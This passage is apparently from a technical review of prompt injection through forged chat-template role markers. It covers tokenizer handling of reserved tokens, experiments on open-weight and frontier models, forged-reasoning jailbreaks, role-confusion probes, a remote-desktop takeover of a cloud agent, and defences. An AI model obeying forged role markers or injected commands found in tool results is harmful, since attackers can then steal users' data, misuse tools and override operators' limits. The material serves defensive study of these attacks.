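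Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents, all running inside the infrastructure of one large, unnamed technology company, so the sample did not cover the wider market. The researchers put forged templates in web pages, source code and the hidden data attached to images. They report that some agents ran an attacker's commands, leaked private data or called tools repeatedly until they used up resources.

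The paper reports over 70 vulnerabilities in commercial products in its abstract, but 70 in its section on the company's agents. Even if each was in a different agent, only about 7% of the agents tested would be vulnerable, far below the success rates on AgentDojo. These rates measure different things, since many of the company's agents may have had no dangerous tools or may have had protections that the benchmark lacks. The researchers don't report a plain-text comparison for these agents, so it isn't clear how many vulnerabilities depended on forged markers.

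The researchers' statement that vendors confirmed all the vulnerabilities is hard to check, because they give details of only two cases outside the 942-agent test. One affects OpenHands and AutoGen, two open-source agent frameworks, when they fetch web pages through the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect models to tools). The researchers say this flaw received a number in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws after they reported it, but they hide part of the number, so readers can't look it up.

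The other case is AgentBay, a service in Alibaba's cloud whose agent operates a remote desktop for the user. The researchers put a forged template in the comments on public web pages. When the agent visited a page to summarise it, the hidden text gave them full control of the desktop. They say the provider verified the finding and thanked them. This case is the more convincing of the two because the paper names the product, describes the attack route and reports a specific response from the provider, although here too the researchers are the only source for that response.

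## Reserved tokens and their look-alikes at the tokenizer

An attacker who forges a message controls only its characters. The server's tokenizer determines whether a forged marker becomes a real reserved token or several ordinary ones, so the operator can weaken some attacks by changing how the server encodes text.

### One marker, two encodings

Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, marks the assistant's turn with a reserved token, written as the word "assistant" with a vertical bar and an angle bracket on each side. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) lists the ids that the tokenizer produces from those characters under two settings.

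| How the tokenizer treats the characters | Ids that the model receives |
|---|---|
| As a reserved token | 32001 |
| As ordinary text | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

The id 29989 appears twice because the marker has two vertical bars. Both encodings decode to the same text, so an operator who logs only text can't tell which one the model received.

A server can use this difference to protect its real markers by writing them as reserved tokens and encoding everything from users, web pages and tools as ordinary text. An attacker can still type something that looks like a marker, but it won't be encoded as the id 32001.

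### Defaults in common serving software

Many servers have not worked this way. Willison was relaying a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in August 2024 that turning typed markers into reserved tokens could create vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". OpenAI had made the same comparison for ChatML in 2023.

Hugging Face had already added a partial remedy in August 2023, an option called split_special_tokens in Transformers, its library for running models. With the option on, the tokenizer encodes the characters of a special token as ordinary text. The option is still off by default, according to the *Tokenizer* page of the library's current documentation.

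Switching the option on doesn't help if the server first joins the whole prompt into one string. The tokenizer then can't distinguish the template's markers from an attacker's identical ones, so it either keeps them all whole or splits them all. The server has to encode the template's text and the outside text separately and then join the token ids.

Willison expected the Transformers function that applies a chat template to handle a marker typed inside a message correctly, but wrote that he would like confirmation. The function normally returns token ids, which Hugging Face describes as including control tokens, but the current documentation doesn't explain what happens to a typed marker. Another page, also titled *Chat Templates*, recommends returning ids directly as usually safer than producing a string and tokenizing it later. However, the risk it describes is duplicated start and end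 tokens, which is unrelated to forgery.

Zhan and colleagues tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models, by typing six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results. Each marker reached the model as its reserved id. An attacker writing to such a server can therefore insert real markers.

Typed special tokens can also crash a server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes text prompts that contained vLLM's placeholders for images or video without the media itself. The software looked for the missing data and hit an error it couldn't handle. Rapid7 lists the affected versions as 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0. The fix concerns images and video, so it isn't evidence that newer versions split typed role markers.

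Other serving programs may have similar problems. *Token Injection* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk, describes crashes caused by prompts made entirely of special tokens. It lists vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM as examples of the kind of software at risk.

### Separating the token from its text

A forged marker could influence a model because its text looks like a marker or because the tokenizer encodes it as a reserved token. Most earlier experiments changed the text and the token ids together, as ChatInject did when it replaced characters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Zhan and colleagues changed only the ids.

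The tests covered four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. The attacks came from InjecAgent, with 400 cases of direct harm, in which the attacker's instruction is to call a harmful tool, and 400 of data stealing, in which it is to send out the user's data. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system message containing the instruction, and then opened a user message. An attack succeeded if the model's next output included a call to the attacker's tool.

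The researchers sent the same text to each model in three conditions:

| Condition | Forged markers | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | One reserved token each | Normal encoding |
| Split | Several ordinary tokens each | Normal encoding |
| Matched | One reserved token each | Some words cut into extra pieces, so that the prompt is as long as in Split |

Splitting a marker removes the reserved id, but it also lengthens the prompt, by 31 to 33 tokens on Llama-3.1 and by 7 or 8 on GLM-4.5. The Matched condition is needed to control for this added length, since a model may behave differently just because familiar text is split into a different number of tokens. A Llama-3.1 prompt with 1,000 tokens in Reserved and 1,032 in Split also has 1,032 in Matched, but in Matched the 32 extra tokens come from splitting ordinary words near the start of the tool result.

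Zhan and colleagues call the difference between Matched and Split the identity gap:

identity gap = attack success rate in Matched − attack success rate in Split

For direct harm on GLM-4.5, the attack succeeded 71.5% of the time in Reserved, 71.1% in Matched and 11.1% in Split. The identity gap (Matched minus Split) is 60.0 percentage points, or about 240 of the 400 cases. The extra tokens alone (Reserved minus Matched) added only 0.4 points.

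If anything, this method should underestimate the gap. Matched cuts words in ways the tokenizer never would, while Split uses the tokenizer's normal encoding of the marker's characters. Any confusion from these cuts would lower success in Matched and make the gap smaller.

### How much the reserved token adds

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three to five runs, and the identity gap in percentage points. In the plain-text version, the attacker wrote the role labels as ordinary words, without markers.

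| Model | Attack | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
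| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, the gap is between 39 and 66 points, so the reserved tokens account for most of the attack's success. When the server splits the markers on Llama-3.1 or Seed-OSS, the attack succeeds less often than plain text without them.

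These large gaps barely changed when the researchers drew two new samples of cases, and the Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS gaps were nearly the same when different software ran the models. Split disturbs the text at the marker itself, while Matched disturbs text some distance before it, and this difference could explain the gaps. When the researchers moved the extra tokens to just after the marker, the direct-harm gap on Llama-3.1 fell from 58.2 to 44.1 points, and the gaps on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS hardly changed. Disturbance near the marker therefore explains part of the Llama-3.1 result, but not most of it.

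Qwen3-8B is different, with a gap of 8.1 points for direct harm and a gap of 0.5 points for data stealing that could easily be chance. The direct-harm gap is also less stable than the others. It was statistically significant in every run for only one of three samples of 400 cases, though a test on all 510 direct-harm cases in InjecAgent gave a gap of 7.1 points that was significant in every run. The gap also depends on the forged message, disappearing with one alternative message and rising to 18.8 points with another.

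Qwen3-8B seems to recognise the marker mainly by its text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker reduced attack success by 39.1 points on this model, but changed it by less than 10 points on the others, including the larger Qwen3-32B.

This recognition depends heavily on reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues switched reasoning off, the direct-harm gap on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Success in Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly. In a run that tested both settings together, the share of Split replies with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%. Without the reserved token, the model apparently has to work out from the text that a new message has begun before it acts on the forged message, a step the token makes unnecessary.

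On Qwen3-32B, the gap rose from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5, it changed by only 2 to 4 points, partly because few Split attacks had succeeded even with reasoning on.

The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's multi-step tasks. On 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B, slightly more than for direct harm in InjecAgent. For Qwen3-32B it was only 6.8 points, compared with about 18 for direct harm in InjecAgent. Llama-3.1 had a gap of 12.4 points on AgentDojo's banking tasks, far below its gaps in InjecAgent, partly because fewer of the banking attacks succeeded to begin with (22.5% in Reserved). The success rate in Split was 6.7%, still a large relative reduction.

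### Evidence that the learned vector matters

A language model first converts each token id into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. To test whether these vectors cause the effect, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. They did this for all 510 direct-harm cases on two models. The table gives success rates in percent.

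| Input at the forged marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own reserved vector | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| The vector of a different reserved token | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| One vector, the average for the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| The ordinary pieces themselves (Split) | 39.8 | 78.2 |

The first three rows have the same prompt length, so token count can't explain their different results. In the second row, the substitute was Qwen3's end-of-text token on one model and a marker for built-in tool calls on the other. Neither token normally opens a message with a role, so the two models don't seem to need the exact marker and may treat any of several reserved tokens as a sign that a new part of the conversation has begun. On Llama-3.1, the vector of an ordinary token also restored the attack, so some ordinary tokens can stand in for reserved ones.

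The evidence is much clearer for Llama-3.1 than for Qwen3-8B, where the averaged vector lowered success by only about 7 points. The researchers didn't run the test on GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS.

They also checked whether a well-chosen set of ordinary tokens could replace the reserved one. There are 90 ways to split Qwen3's start-of-message marker into ordinary tokens from the tokenizer's vocabulary. For each marker, they compared the split whose average vector was closest to the reserved token's vector with the most distant split of the same length. Using the closer split raised success by at most 17 points on the Qwen3 models and didn't help on Llama-3.1. Restoring the reserved token added another 18 to 47 points.

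### Base and instruction-tuned models

Zhan and colleagues' explanation is that reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries during post-training, so the model learns to expect a new instruction after one. If this is right, a base model, which hasn't had post-training, should respond less to reserved markers than its instruction-tuned version.

The researchers tested this on three pairs of models. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so they couldn't score the replies as before. Instead, they made each model begin a tool call and compared its raw scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. A positive number in the table means reserved markers favoured the attacker's tool more than split markers did.

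| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

In all three pairs, the preference for reserved markers was stronger in the instruction-tuned model, as the explanation predicts. However, instruction-tuned Seed-OSS has a lower preference score than Qwen3-8B, even though its identity gap on actual attacks is about seven times as large. The scores are therefore good evidence about the direction of the change, but they don't predict how much an attacker gains.

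### Why an earlier test found no effect

Deng and colleagues had already tried splitting each marker into single characters on Qwen3-8B. The probability of the attacker's tool call went from 100.00% to 99.99%. The model's measured attention to the attacker's text fell from 10.82 to 6.22, so splitting changed how the model processed the prompt. But because the probability barely moved, they concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and doesn't require particular special tokens.

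Zhan and colleagues used the same character-by-character split on their own Qwen3-8B cases and found that attack success fell by 54.2 points relative to a control of equal length. They attribute the disagreement with Deng and colleagues to the probability that the earlier study measured. In the 209 of their own cases that fit that study's selection rule (the forged template works and plain text fails), this probability was always above 99% before the split, so any weakening of the attack was hard to detect. After the split, it still averaged 99.860%. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.52% to 55.72%.

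For this measurement, Zhan and colleagues made the model begin a tool call and compared only the names of the available tools. In an actual run, the model can reason first or decide not to call a tool. This may be why the probability stayed near 100% even though more than half of the attacks stopped working.

Zhan and colleagues' explanation is convincing, but their experiment doesn't fully reproduce the earlier one. Deng and colleagues describe their figure as the probability of the token that begins a tool call, while Zhan and colleagues measured the tool name that follows it. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test the optimised template from the earlier study. One of their own alternative messages succeeded about 94% of the time on Qwen3-8B whether or not they split its markers, so splitting may not weaken some forged messages on that model. The earlier null result is still a poor basis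 for a general claim about special tokens, because it comes from the model that depended on them least.

### Tool markers that the option misses

The split_special_tokens option applies only to tokens that a tokenizer's configuration declares special. Many configurations list the markers for tool calls and tool results as added tokens but don't declare them special. If someone types one of these markers, the tokenizer turns it into a single id even when the option is on, and gives no error. Hugging Face's documentation describes a related case, in which a token that loses its special status is still an added token and the tokenizer won't split it.

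To find out how common this is, Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded every added token with the option on and off. If both settings gave the same single id, the option didn't cover that token. They also checked that an attacker could get the id into the prompt by typing the token's text in a message.

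The 400 models had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option left at least one tool-protocol token intact. The number left intact ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. The option left 6 intact in Qwen3, 10 in GLM-4.5, 13 in DeepSeek-V3.1, and none in Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss.

The researchers' category of tool-protocol tokens includes markers for reasoning as well as for tools, so 255 is not an exact count of the models that leave their tool-result markers exposed. The finding still shows that an operator can't assume the option covers every marker in the template.

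The missed tokens also help attackers. Zhan and colleagues used only these tokens to forge a message that closed the real tool result and opened a fake one. The identity gap was 11.7 points on Qwen3-8B, 19.9 on Qwen3-32B, 15.7 on GLM-4.5 and 9.4 on Seed-OSS. With reserved tokens, this attack's success rate was lower than that of a forged system message by 18 points on Qwen3-32B and 51 points on GLM-4.5. The option therefore covers the markers used in the stronger attack, but not those around tool results, through which agents receive most text from strangers.

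### Why closed services may differ

These experiments required control over the token ids the model received. Closed services normally accept only text, so an outsider can't send both encodings of a forged message and compare the results. The provider could run the comparison on its own model.

A provider can reject messages that contain typed markers, for example by using a setting in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library. Token counts may show how a service handles markers in a user's message, but the service could handle markers in tool results differently.

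An outsider who knew how the service encoded markers would still not know how strongly the model responds to them. Among the open-weight models, the gap ranged from almost nothing to 66 points, and for direct harm it more than doubled between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, so these results give no basis for estimating it in a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The attacks that used borrowed markers on closed models don't help either, since those markers may have worked as ordinary text.

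The same problem arises when another company hosts an open-weight model. On Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues measured direct-harm success rates of 84.8% with forged markers and 20.4% with plain text. They contrast these with the 65.9% and 10.7% that Chang and colleagues got from a hosted service, where outsiders couldn't observe the tokenization. The service may have split some of the markers. But the plain-text attack, which had no markers to split, also succeeded less often there, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

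## How models decide who is speaking

When a server splits forged markers into ordinary tokens, the only reserved tokens left in the prompt are the real ones. A model that always read the role word after the latest reserved opening token would then identify the speaker correctly, whatever an attacker typed. Models don't reliably follow this rule, and researchers have run several experiments to find out what they do instead.

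### The correct rule and two shortcuts

The rule is easy for a language model to follow. Edelman and colleagues designed a network with only two layers that does so. The first layer records, for each role word, whether the token just before it was a real opening marker. The second layer finds the latest role word that came right after a real marker and reads it.

With different settings, the same network can use either of two shortcuts to assign a role. It can use the content, since a short request usually comes from a user and a block of JSON usually comes from a tool. Or it can use the latest role word that follows anything resembling an opening marker, whether real or forged. The table shows when each shortcut gives the right role.

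| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Forged markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Read the role after a real or forged marker | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the role after a real marker only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

All three rules work on ordinary conversations, so training on such conversations does little to favor the correct rule. For their small network, Edelman and colleagues prove that the two marker rules produce identical internal states on any conversation without forged markers, so training on that data can't distinguish the two. The proof concerns a network built by hand and doesn't show how any commercial model works, but ordinary chat data also lacks forged markers.

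### What happens inside a model when the markers are wrong

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure which role a model internally assigns to each piece of text. They used probes, simple classifiers applied to the numbers a model computes for each token.

To train the probe, the researchers put each of 250 passages of web text inside the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same for every role, the probe could learn to predict the role only from the effect of the markers. A probe trained on real conversations would have been hard to interpret, because user messages have both a user's markers and a user's style.

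The first test of the probes used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers in place, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation marked as a user message. In the last case, the probes assigned the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text.

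They then marked each of 200 conversations as a tool result, as if an attacker had planted it in a web page. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the probe assigned to the user role for text that users wrote.

| Model | Correctly marked as user text | Marked as a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 |
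| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 |

Changing the markers lowered the probability by only 3 to 12 points. If the markers determined the role, the probabilities in the last column would be close to zero.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents "marked as user text" and "sounds like user text" as the same thing, and goes by style when the two conflict. They call this role confusion. Measurements on four open-weight models support this conclusion, but they depend on the probes. Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on single messages were less consistent than probes trained on whole conversations. Single-message probes may therefore underestimate the effect of the markers that separate one message from the next.

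### Whether role confusion changes behaviour

A model could represent a role wrongly and still behave correctly, so Ye and colleagues also tested whether attacks worked. They added forged reasoning, written to resemble the target model's own, to 313 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models, compared with 0% to 4% for the requests alone.

The style of the forged reasoning mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Forgeries that justified an answer with absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for more plausible ones. When another model rewrote the forgeries in normal prose but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing the phrase "The user" reduced success to 42%, and turning the clipped sentences into standard ones reduced it to 26%.

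The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by how strongly the model represented the forgery as its own reasoning. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Half of the attempts were the rewritten versions, which already had a low success rate and low probe scores, so this result is less independent than it looks.

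A test on agents provides better evidence because the attacker's command never changed. The command was for gpt-oss-20b to upload a file of secrets, and the researchers hid it in web pages, each time wrapped in one of 212 text frames. Some frames stated in plain words who had written the command, some imitated chat headers, and some gave no sign of a role. Across 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the group where the command's probe score for user text was lowest to 70% in the group where it was highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role indicated by each frame. A frame could also affect obedience in ways the probe doesn't measure, so the result doesn't prove that role confusion caused every success.

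Frames that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by probe score. The highest-ranked frame was a ChatML-style user header, although gpt-oss uses Harmony. This may partly explain why attackers can succeed with markers borrowed from another model.

### Task and position as cues

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether training against prompt injection teaches a model about roles or only makes it less likely to obey certain phrases. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, then gave it system prompts with instructions to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence telling it to ignore those limits.

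This sentence should have no effect in a user message, but a model that tracks roles should refuse less often when it appears in the system message, because it then comes from the source that set the limits. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time with the sentence in the user message and 74% with it in the system message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training seems to have made the model disregard the sentence wherever it appeared. Some of these refusals are defensible, since a system prompt that sets limits and then cancels them is contradictory, but the change still shows that the model became less sensitive to the role.

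To study this under simpler conditions, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system message contained a task, and the model had to perform it on the user's text. For example, if the task was to classify questions and the user asked what would happen if humans lived forever, the model had to classify the question rather than answer it.

The trained model resisted many attacks it had never seen, but it had partly learned to recognise task types. When a user asked for a grammar check, which resembled tasks in the training data, the model followed that request and ignored its real task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed. Adding examples with swapped contents to the training data removed much of this weakness and raised resistance to one set of prompt-extraction attacks from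 33% to 96%.

The improved model relied on a different shortcut, treating the start of the prompt as the system's instruction. In one test, the model had to check whether a password appeared in a message designed to make it say something else. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when general statements, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the task.

The meaning of the extra statements might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also replaced them with empty tokens. In another version, they kept the text the same and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. In both cases, as the task moved farther from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction.

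Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with their probes. When they placed gpt-oss-20b's standard system message 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation, the probes assigned it an average probability of only 5% of being system text, compared with close to 100% for unmarked text at the beginning. The two studies used different models and methods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that position alone can lead a model to treat text as system text, at least in smaller open-weight models.

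The reason is less certain. Wang and colleagues guess that pretraining gives models strong mechanisms for noticing the first tokens of a text, but much weaker ones for noticing chat markers, which are rare in pretraining data. They did find markers hard to strengthen. When they also trained the vectors of the markers around the role word, resistance to the prompt-extraction attacks rose only from 33% to 35%. This small gain is consistent with their guess but doesn't test it.

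### Injected requests compared with real ones

Edelman and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. They gave each model a tool result containing a forged continuation of the conversation, with imitation markers and a request that seemed to come from the user. They report that the tokenizer split the forged markers into ordinary tokens every time, so the correct rule would have defeated the attack. Outsiders can't directly check this for closed models.

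They wanted to know whether a model treats a forged request like a real one, which is different from whether it will do something harmful. A model may refuse to forward a security code even when the real user asks, and its refusal of an injected request would then say nothing about roles. So they ran over a hundred pairs of tasks per model from AgentDojo's workspace group, and measured how often the model completed the attacker's task in each situation:

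ratio = success when a tool result contains the request / success when the user makes the request

| Model | Ratio (%) | Tool result contains the request (%) | User makes the request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9 | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 |

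The ratio compares how often a model carries out injected tasks with how often it carries out the same tasks when the user asks, so a ratio of 96.2% doesn't mean that 96.2% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.4 carried out slightly less than half of the injected tasks, and only about half of the same tasks when the user asked. Claude Opus 5 has the highest ratio in the table but the second-lowest rate of successful attacks.

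The ratio can exceed 100% because its two rates come from separate runs, so the injected rate can be the higher one. For Opus 5, the difference is about one percentage point. Edelman and colleagues say 100% is within the margin of error and doubt that the model actually follows injected requests more often than users' requests. The conditions also differ slightly, since the real user made the request after the first task finished and the injected request arrived during it.

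They also ran a simpler test of their own, drawing the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of 24, which covered bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Without an attack, the models chose the correct action more than 95% of the time, so they could do these tasks and rarely refused them. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% on Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the tasks, such as wiring the total of an invoice to an outside account, would be plainly harmful if a stranger requested them.

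Resistance evidently depends on the setting as well as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower figure in the simple test, but its AgentDojo ratio was 96.3%, so the lower figure does not indicate general resistance. Opus 4.8 failed completely in the simple test but had the lowest AgentDojo ratio.

These tests compare a complete forgery with a real request. They don't include the same injected request without markers, so they don't show how much the imitation markers contributed.

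### The effect of the tool's output format

The main AgentDojo test gave the attacker an advantage because the software passed the injected text to the model unchanged. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a notation for structured data, and replaces special characters with codes. A line break replaced this way, for example, no longer starts a new line, so a forged message looks less like a separate message.

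Edelman and colleagues repeated the test with YAML, and then with JSON, escaping line breaks and quotation marks in the injected text. GPT-5.4 remained vulnerable in both formats, with ratios of 86.6% under YAML and 82.6% under JSON. The attack didn't succeed against Claude Opus 5 under YAML, though they give no figure, but it did under JSON, with a ratio of 83.6% (95% confidence interval 75.6% to 91.8%).

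Opus 5 therefore can't be relying on escaping alone, since the JSON version had escaping too. The model may be more familiar with injections in one format, or the forged text may have suited JSON better, but the experiment doesn't show which. A good result in one output format is weak evidence that another will do as well.

### Asking the model who sent a message

An agent's actions depend on its goals and caution as well as on roles, so Edelman and colleagues also asked models about roles directly. They chose a few words from a conversation and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compared how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" with the correct answer.

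In one version, they combined the content of several real messages into one message without markers between them, so only the content was misleading. In the other, they filled every message with random web text, which gave no clue about the speaker, and added forged markers. They tried several styles of forged marker and used the most effective one for each model.

Forged markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with forged markers. Random web text has no style that could identify a speaker, so these results contradict a strict version of the role-confusion account, in which style alone determines the role. Different models seem to combine cues in different proportions.

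Those proportions are hard to measure. Edelman and colleagues note that the results change with the wording of the question, and that a model may use different cues in different contexts. The experiment also used the best forged marker for each model, which makes that cue look stronger than it would with an average forgery. The results are better evidence that both shortcuts exist than they are for any ranking of models.

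### Why training against one cue leaves the other

Companies train their models to resist known injections. Edelman and colleagues built a toy model to test whether such training would eventually teach the correct rule. The model had two layers and read conversations made of meaningless tokens. Each role drew its tokens from its own distribution, which served as its style, and the model had to respond differently to users and tools.

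The training followed the stages used for a real model. At first, 90% of the text had no markers, and the other 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens. The model was then trained on conversations with reserved markers. In the final stage, half of the conversations contained a message written in the wrong role's style, but the correct response still depended on the real role.

After the last stage, the model handled misleading style well, which had fooled it before, but it became vulnerable to forged markers alone. Forgeries that used both cues worked almost as well as before. The model's attention (a measure of which earlier tokens influence its next prediction) had moved from the content to the role words, but it was similar whether those words followed real or forged markers. The last stage had penalized reliance on style, and the model could avoid that penalty by relying on markers, whether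 or not it distinguished real ones from forged ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a message. They trained one against misleading content and the other against forged markers. The table gives accuracy in percent on injections that neither version had seen in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
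|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content only | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Other forged markers | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Each kind of training worked completely on new examples of the same kind but barely helped with the other. Training against a few styles of forged marker was enough for the model to reject other styles, including imitations of its own format. However, the test measured answers to a question, not an agent's actions, and neither version was trained against both cues.

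Edelman and colleagues suggest this could explain why frontier models resist many injections but still accept forged messages. The explanation is plausible, but they infer it from a toy model and one open-weight model. Nobody outside the companies knows which attacks GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5 were trained on, or can inspect what the models learned from them.

### How this fits with the benefits of splitting

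Edelman and colleagues report near-total success on most models in their simple test, even though the forged markers were split. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhan and colleagues, who found that splitting forged markers greatly weakened attacks on open-weight models such as GLM-4.5 and Llama-3.1.

The injected text explains some of the difference. Zhan and colleagues mostly used a short forged system message, while Edelman and colleagues forged a longer exchange with a request in the user's voice. Zhan and colleagues also tried a forgery closer to that exchange, in which the assistant confirms that the tool call worked and the user then gives the attacker's instruction. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 510 direct-harm cases.

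| Model | Forged text | Reserved markers | Split markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | System message | 84.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Assistant reply, then user request | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | System message | 98.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Assistant reply, then user request | 100.0 | 45.4 |

On Qwen3-8B, the more natural exchange made the reserved tokens unnecessary, but on Llama-3.1 they still raised the success rate by more than 50 points. GLM-4.5 was in between. Changing the forged role from system to user raised the success rate of split markers from 11.4% to 35.8%, but reserved markers still had a 34-point advantage. Edelman and colleagues write that the attack works without real special tokens when "implemented correctly", and these results support that claim for some models but not for Llama-3.1.

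The models also differ. The newer closed models may have a stronger form of Qwen3-8B's apparent ability to recognise a split marker from its text, which would make them easier to fool with text alone, but this is conjecture. Greater size alone doesn't seem to strengthen this ability, since the reserved tokens mattered more on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-8B.

The studies also measure different things. Zhan and colleagues compare two encodings of the same attack, while Edelman and colleagues compare a split forgery with a real request. If a split forgery succeeds 100% of the time, reserved tokens can't raise the success rate. But where the ratio is about 63%, as with Claude Opus 4.8, a real reserved token might make the attack considerably stronger. A high ratio shows that splitting isn't enough to stop an attack, but splitting may still weaken it.

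The results on open-weight models also show that style can't explain everything. On GLM-4.5, for example, the direct-harm instruction failed as plain text but usually worked between reserved markers. The instruction's style was the same in both cases, so the markers must have had a large effect on how the model treated it. Ye and colleagues' probes instead measured how real markers around a whole conversation affected the model's internal representation of text with a strong style of its own.

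The most direct way to settle the remaining disagreement would be to run Edelman and colleagues' forged exchanges on Zhan and colleagues' four models with both encodings. If splitting still blocked most attacks on Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5, the disagreement would be mainly due to differences between the models. If it didn't, the short forged system message would have made splitting look more effective than it is.

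## Defences and what each one secures

Some defences against forged messages use software to block a token or an action even if the model treats the forged message as genuine. Others only make the model less likely to treat it that way. The table shows what protection an operator still has after a forgery succeeds.

| Defence | Where it acts | What still holds if the model is fooled |
|---|---|---|
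| Secret format | In what attackers know | Nothing |
| Splitting typed markers | Tokenizer | The attacker's text contains no reserved tokens |
| Escaping | Software that formats tool results | Other programs still read the text as data |
| Training in the instruction hierarchy | Model | Nothing |
| Role embeddings and separate streams | Model's input | Each token still carries the correct role |
| Role detector | Model's internal activity | The service may still notice the mistake |
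| Permissions and confirmation | Software that runs the tools | The service still refuses forbidden actions |
| Separating data from the plan | Software that runs the tools | The attacker can't add a step to the plan |

### Keeping the format secret

An attacker who doesn't know a service's markers has to recover or guess them, which takes some effort. Having the right markers also matters a lot against certain models. GLM-4.5, for example, almost never obeyed instructions between another model's markers, so if its format were private, an attacker who could only use other models' templates would rarely succeed.

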